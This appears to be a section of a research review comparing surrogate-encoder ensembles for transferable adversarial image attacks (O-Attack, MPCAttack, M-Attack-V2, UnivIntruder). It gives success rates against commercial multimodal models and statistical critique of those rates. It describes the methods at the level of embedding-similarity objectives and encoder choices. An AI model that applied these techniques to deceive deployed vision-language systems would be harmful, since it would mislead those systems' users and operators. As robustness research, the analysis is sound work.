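X-Transfer's larger pools added several kinds of encoder at once. Two attacks from 2026 make the effect of added encoders easier to see, because each adds only one or two known encoders to a small set. O-Attack adds a second B/32 to the usual three CLIP encoders. M-Attack-V2 adds two non-CLIP models to its four CLIP encoders. Its gains are much larger than O-Attack's, but its results also vary much more between runs.

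### A second B/32 in O-Attack

Nie and colleagues ran O-Attack with different numbers of CLIP encoders on six commercial models, at a threshold of 0.5. The average ASR was 60.0% with one encoder, 70.3% and 74.9% with two sets that were apparently both pairs, 81.4% with the usual three encoders and 82.2% with four. The table shows the ASR on each model for the three encoder sets with the highest averages.

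| Victim | Better of the two pairs | B/16, B/32, g/14 | The same three and LAION-trained B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 82.0 |
| Claude 4.6 | 82.7 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 78.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 78.4 | 85.7 | 86.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 74.6 | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 80.0 |

Going from that pair to three encoders added 10 points on GPT-5.4 and 12 on Gemini, but nothing on Claude. The fourth encoder added 5 points on GPT-5.4, lowered the rate on Gemini by 3 and changed the other four rates by less than 2.

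The four-encoder rates are all whole numbers, which suggests that they come from 100 image pairs, while the three-encoder rates come from 1,000. If so, the 95% interval for the 0.8-point average gain extends at least 3 points either way, and up to 8 if the same images tend to fail on every victim. The true effect could therefore be a gain of several points or a small loss.

For comparison, O-Attack gained 21.4 points between one encoder and three, or 13.5 points per doubling. If success kept growing with the logarithm of the number of encoders at that rate, the fourth would add

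$$13.5\times\log_2\frac{4}{3}\approx5.6\ \text{points}$$

The measured gain is well below that, though the interval is too wide to rule out a gain that large. A smaller gain would be unsurprising because the new encoder adds little variety. It has the same architecture and patch size as the B/32 already in the set, and it was trained on the same LAION data as g/14. O-Attack also weights every encoder equally, so adding this one raises the weight on 32-pixel patches from a third to a half and lowers the weight on g/14 from a third to a quarter.

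Adding the same B/32 probably accounted for most of M-Attack-V2's lead over M-Attack on Claude 3.7. There was less room for improvement on Claude 4.6, because O-Attack already succeeded 81.6% of the time without the B/32.

### MPCAttack's three types of training

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* that an attack made only on CLIP encoders also neglects whatever CLIP training neglects. (They are not the Li and colleagues who developed M-Attack.) Their MPCAttack adds DINOv2 B and InternVL3-1B, a small open multimodal model, to M-Attack's three CLIP encoders. DINOv2 learned from images alone. InternVL3's image encoder, which has about 300 million parameters, was trained together with a language model to answer questions about images.

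InternVL3 also writes descriptions of the source and target images. CLIP's text encoder turns these into embeddings, and the attack blends them with CLIP's image embeddings. MPCAttack then scales the embedding from each type of training to length 1 and joins the three end to end. With $c$, $m$ and $v$ for CLIP, InternVL3 and DINOv2, the similarity between two joined embeddings $z$ and $z'$ is simply

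$$\cos(z,z')=\tfrac13\big[\cos(z_c,z'_c)+\cos(z_m,z'_m)+\cos(z_v,z'_v)\big]$$

The attack raises this similarity for the target image and lowers it for the source image. This formula gives each of the three types a weight of one third at every step, although Li, Xu and colleagues describe the method as balancing them adaptively. One type can still dominate if its gradients are larger. DINOv2 and InternVL3 together have two thirds of the weight, compared with two fifths when M-Attack-V2 averages over the same five encoders.

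Removing the encoders trained in any one way weakened MPCAttack, and removing the CLIP encoders weakened it most. This comparison favours CLIP because the attack uses three CLIP encoders, including the only encoder with 32-pixel patches, and just one encoder of each other type.

Replacing encoders allows a fairer comparison than adding them. Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the three CLIP encoders with three from SigLIP 2, and the attack transferred less well. The replacements were two Base encoders, with 16- and 32-pixel patches, and a giant one with 16-pixel patches. Their sizes and patch sizes were close to those of the originals, so the main differences were the training method and data. This is the best evidence so far that CLIP encoders are better surrogates than SigLIP encoders, although the paper shows the size of the effect only in a chart.

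Replacing DINOv2 with DINOv3 made little difference. Replacing InternVL3-1B with InternVL3-2B helped, which Li, Xu and colleagues take as a sign that larger multimodal models transfer better. This is weak evidence about encoder size, because both versions have an image encoder of about 300 million parameters and differ mainly in their language models. The larger language model may have produced better descriptions, or its training may have improved the image encoder.

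The most useful results come from adding encoders trained in the other ways to M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which normally use only the three CLIP encoders. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent on 1,000 image pairs at a threshold of 0.5.

| Victim | M-Attack | M-Attack with added types | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack with added types | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3 | 24.2 | 20.0 | 32.7 | 32.5 |
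| InternVL3-8B | 68.1 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 88.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9 | 69.6 | 63.8 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 31.0 | 33.0 | 38.3 | 42.4 | 58.2 |
| Average | 44.1 | 51.6 | 48.6 | 58.1 | 63.3 |

With 1,000 pairs, a gain of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be chance, so the added models clearly helped on the first three victims. The gains of about 12 points on InternVL3-8B are less informative because it belongs to the same family as one of the added models. But the attack also gained 9 to 10 points on LLaVA-1.5, even though its image encoder is a CLIP encoder, and 7 to 13 on Qwen2.5-VL.

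Attack success rates on GLM rose by 2 and 4 points, which could be chance. In the untargeted test, where any wrong description counts as a success, M-Attack's rate on GLM fell from 61.2% to 59.2% with the added models, so the paper's claim that they helped on every victim model in both settings is not quite right.

Even the clear gains do not show the effect of training alone, because the number of encoders also rises from three to five. Adding two more CLIP encoders might have helped as well.

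Among older commercial models, MPCAttack beat FOA-Attack by 15 points on GPT-4o, 19 on GPT-5 and 29 on Gemini 2.0. There was no clear difference on Claude 3.5, where MPCAttack succeeded 8.2% of the time and FOA-Attack 7.3%. DINOv2 and InternVL3 both have 14-pixel patches, and coarse patches had worked better in every test on the Claude models of that period. BLIP-2, which also has 14-pixel patches, hadn't helped on Claude either when it was swapped into M-Attack's set. On Claude 4.6, however, Nie and colleagues measured success rates of 76.7% for MPCAttack and 50.2% for FOA-Attack.

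However, attacks can reach high success rates without mixed training. Across ten commercial models, Nie and colleagues found that MPCAttack averaged 64.6% and M-Attack-V2, with four CLIP encoders, averaged 65.5%. The gaps were larger on individual models, with MPCAttack 11 points ahead on Gemini 3.1 and 13 behind on Grok 4.3. O-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders, beat both on all ten models.

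### Two more encoders in M-Attack-V2

Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 with three sets of encoders and kept every other setting fixed. The table shows the ASR in per cent on 100 pairs at a threshold of 0.3.

| Victim | Four CLIP encoders | The same four, DINOv2 B and InternVL3-1B | MPCAttack's five |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 | 73 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61 | 75 | 62 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76 | 83 | 81 |
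| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97 | 99 | 98 |
| Grok 4.7 | 98 | 99 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95 | 99 | 99 |

Attacks on the last three victims succeed too often to distinguish the sets of encoders. On GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, the two additional encoders raised success by 13, 14 and 7 points. The share of images that matched all keywords also rose, from 20% to 29% on Astra, from 16% to 28% on Sol and from 18% to 24% on Luna.

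All three sets contain OpenAI's B/16 and B/32 and a large LAION-trained encoder. The set of four adds the LAION-trained B/32, MPCAttack's set of five adds DINOv2 and InternVL3, and the set of six adds all three. Comparing the sets of five and six therefore shows the effect of adding a second B/32, the LAION-trained one, which O-Attack also added.

| Change | Astra | Sol | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
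| Add DINOv2 and InternVL3 to the four CLIP encoders | +13 | +14 | +7 |
| Add the second B/32 to MPCAttack's five | −1 | +13 | +2 |
| Replace the second B/32 with DINOv2 and InternVL3 | +14 | +1 | +5 |

On Astra, all the benefit seems to come from DINOv2 and InternVL3. On Sol, these two helped only together with the second B/32, which had no effect on Astra. There is no obvious reason for two models from one developer to differ so sharply, so noise is a more likely explanation.

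This reading assumes that all three sets use the same large encoder. MPCAttack lists g/14 among its models. If Zhao and colleagues' "G/14" means bigG in the other two sets, comparisons with MPCAttack's set also involve a change in encoder size.

### Variation between runs of the same attack

M-Attack-V2 used the same four CLIP encoders each time it reached 60, 68 and 69% on Astra. With those encoders, it succeeded on Luna for 76% of pairs in the main comparison, 58% in the tests of the method's components and of the perturbation budget, and 72% in the test of step sizes.

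The settings seem to match. The main comparison and the other two tests all use the default perturbation budget, number of steps, number of crops and step size. Zhao and colleagues give one random seed for all experiments and do not explain the differences. The victims' answers vary between queries, but that may not be the only cause. A gap of more than 13 points would be unusual even between runs on separate sets of 100 pairs, and these runs used the same pairs. The 18-point gap on Luna suggests that something else changed, perhaps the perturbed images or the version of the model behind the interface.

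M-Attack's results also vary. At what should be its default setting, it succeeded against Astra on 40% of pairs in one place and 35% in another, and against Sol on 40% and 31%.

The next table compares the larger encoder sets with all the runs of the four-encoder set, including runs at three other step sizes. Those runs serve as rough repeats because step size had little effect on M-Attack-V2.

| Encoders and run | Astra | Sol | Luna | Average |
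|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four CLIP, main comparison | 60 | 61 | 76 | 65.7 |
| Four CLIP, component and budget tests | 68 | 64 | 58 | 63.3 |
| Four CLIP, step-size test, default step | 69 | 69 | 72 | 70.0 |
| Four CLIP, step 0.25 | 64 | 66 | 75 | 68.3 |
| Four CLIP, step 0.5 | 68 | 69 | 79 | 72.0 |
| Four CLIP, step 1 | 70 | 72 | 75 | 72.3 |
| MPCAttack's five | 74 | 62 | 81 | 72.3 |
| Six encoders | 73 | 75 | 83 | 77.0 |

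The six averages for the four-encoder set have a mean of 68.6% and a standard deviation of 3.6 points. From these, the 95% range for the average of one more such run is

$$68.6\pm2.57\times3.6\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac16}\approx68.6\pm10$$

or about 59 to 79%. The 77.0% for six encoders is near the top of this range but inside it. The set of six also beat every four-encoder run on each of the three victims, which would be a fairly lucky result if the additional encoders did nothing. A real gain is therefore more likely than not, and the best estimate of its size is 8 points instead of the 11 in the main comparison. MPCAttack's five encoders did no better on average than the best run with four CLIP encoders.

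Even if the gain is real, it has several possible causes. VCP-Attack's average on open victims also rose, by 5.5 points, when it went from four encoders to six, although all six were trained on captioned images. The number of encoders alone could therefore explain much of an 8-point gain. Resolution could also contribute, since InternVL3-1B accepts 448-pixel images, twice the input resolution of M-Attack-V2's other encoders. A pair of DINOv2 encoders reached 91% on GPT-4o without CLIP, so DINOv2 can transfer well on its own.

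A fair control would replace DINOv2 B and InternVL3-1B with two CLIP encoders of similar size, such as the LAION-trained B/16 and OpenAI's 336-pixel L/14. If the six CLIP encoders did as well as the mixed set, different training would not be the reason for the gain. The test would need more than 100 pairs and several runs per set. Zhao and colleagues have already measured the four-encoder set on 1,000 pairs, which would provide a baseline for the larger sets.

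### CLIP, SigLIP and ImageBind as the only surrogate

Using one surrogate at a time removes the problem of number. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, did this with UnivIntruder, an attack that computes a single pattern to add to any picture. The pattern $\tau$ has to shift the embedding of a picture $x$ in the same direction as the shift from the text of its true label $y$ to that of a chosen label $y_t$. With $f$ for the image encoder and $h$ for the text encoder, the attack increases

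$$\cos\big(f(x+\tau)-f(x),\ h(y_t)-h(y)\big)$$

and lowers the same similarity for all other labels. Subtracting the clean picture's embedding removes whatever the training pictures happen to have in common.

The victims in this comparison are image classifiers trained on ImageNet, not multimodal models. The usual perturbation budget in these tests is 32, twice that of most attacks on commercial models. The table shows how often, in per cent, the victims' top prediction was the chosen label, "hen".

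| Victim family | CLIP | SigLIP | ImageBind |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2 | 49.8 | 70.2 |
| VGG | 65.8 | 62.5 | 76.3 |
| MobileNet | 85.1 | 70.9 | 88.2 |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4 | 46.7 | 59.5 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 | 69.5 | 76.7 |
| ViT | 63.4 | 14.7 | 39.4 |
| Swin | 40.8 | 46.2 | 44.3 |
| Average | 69.7 | 51.5 | 65.0 |

CLIP did better than SigLIP on six of the seven families. The gap was widest on standard vision transformers (ViT), and excluding them reduces the overall gap from 18 points to 13. MPCAttack's swap of CLIP for SigLIP 2 also favored CLIP, but this comparison is less controlled than that one. The CLIP encoder here was the LAION-trained B/32, which has 32-pixel patches, while the original SigLIP encoders all have 14- or 16-pixel patches. The coarser patches could therefore account for some of CLIP's lead.

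ImageBind, a model that links pictures with sound, depth and other kinds of data, uses the frozen image encoder from the LAION-trained CLIP H/14. Comparing the CLIP and ImageBind columns is therefore closer to comparing a small and a large CLIP encoder than to testing a third type of training. B/32 was 5 points ahead on average with about a seventh of the parameters, although H/14 did better on VGG, MobileNet and Swin.

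Xu and colleagues also tried the patterns made with B/32 on commercial models, using 100 pictures and a budget of 16. Claude 3.5 mentioned a hen without identifying it as an artificial overlay in 80% of its answers, GPT-4 in 64% and GPT-4o in 54%. Claude named only the hen in 52% of cases, compared with 34% for GPT-4 and 16% for GPT-4o. The first three rates average 66%, and O-Attack averaged 60.0% with one encoder on newer commercial models, but the two figures are hard to compare because one fixed label is probably an easier goal than the content of an arbitrary target image. Claude's higher rates fit the earlier finding that B/32 was most useful against the Claude models of that period. SigLIP and ImageBind were compared with CLIP only on the classifiers, so their ranking could be different on commercial models.
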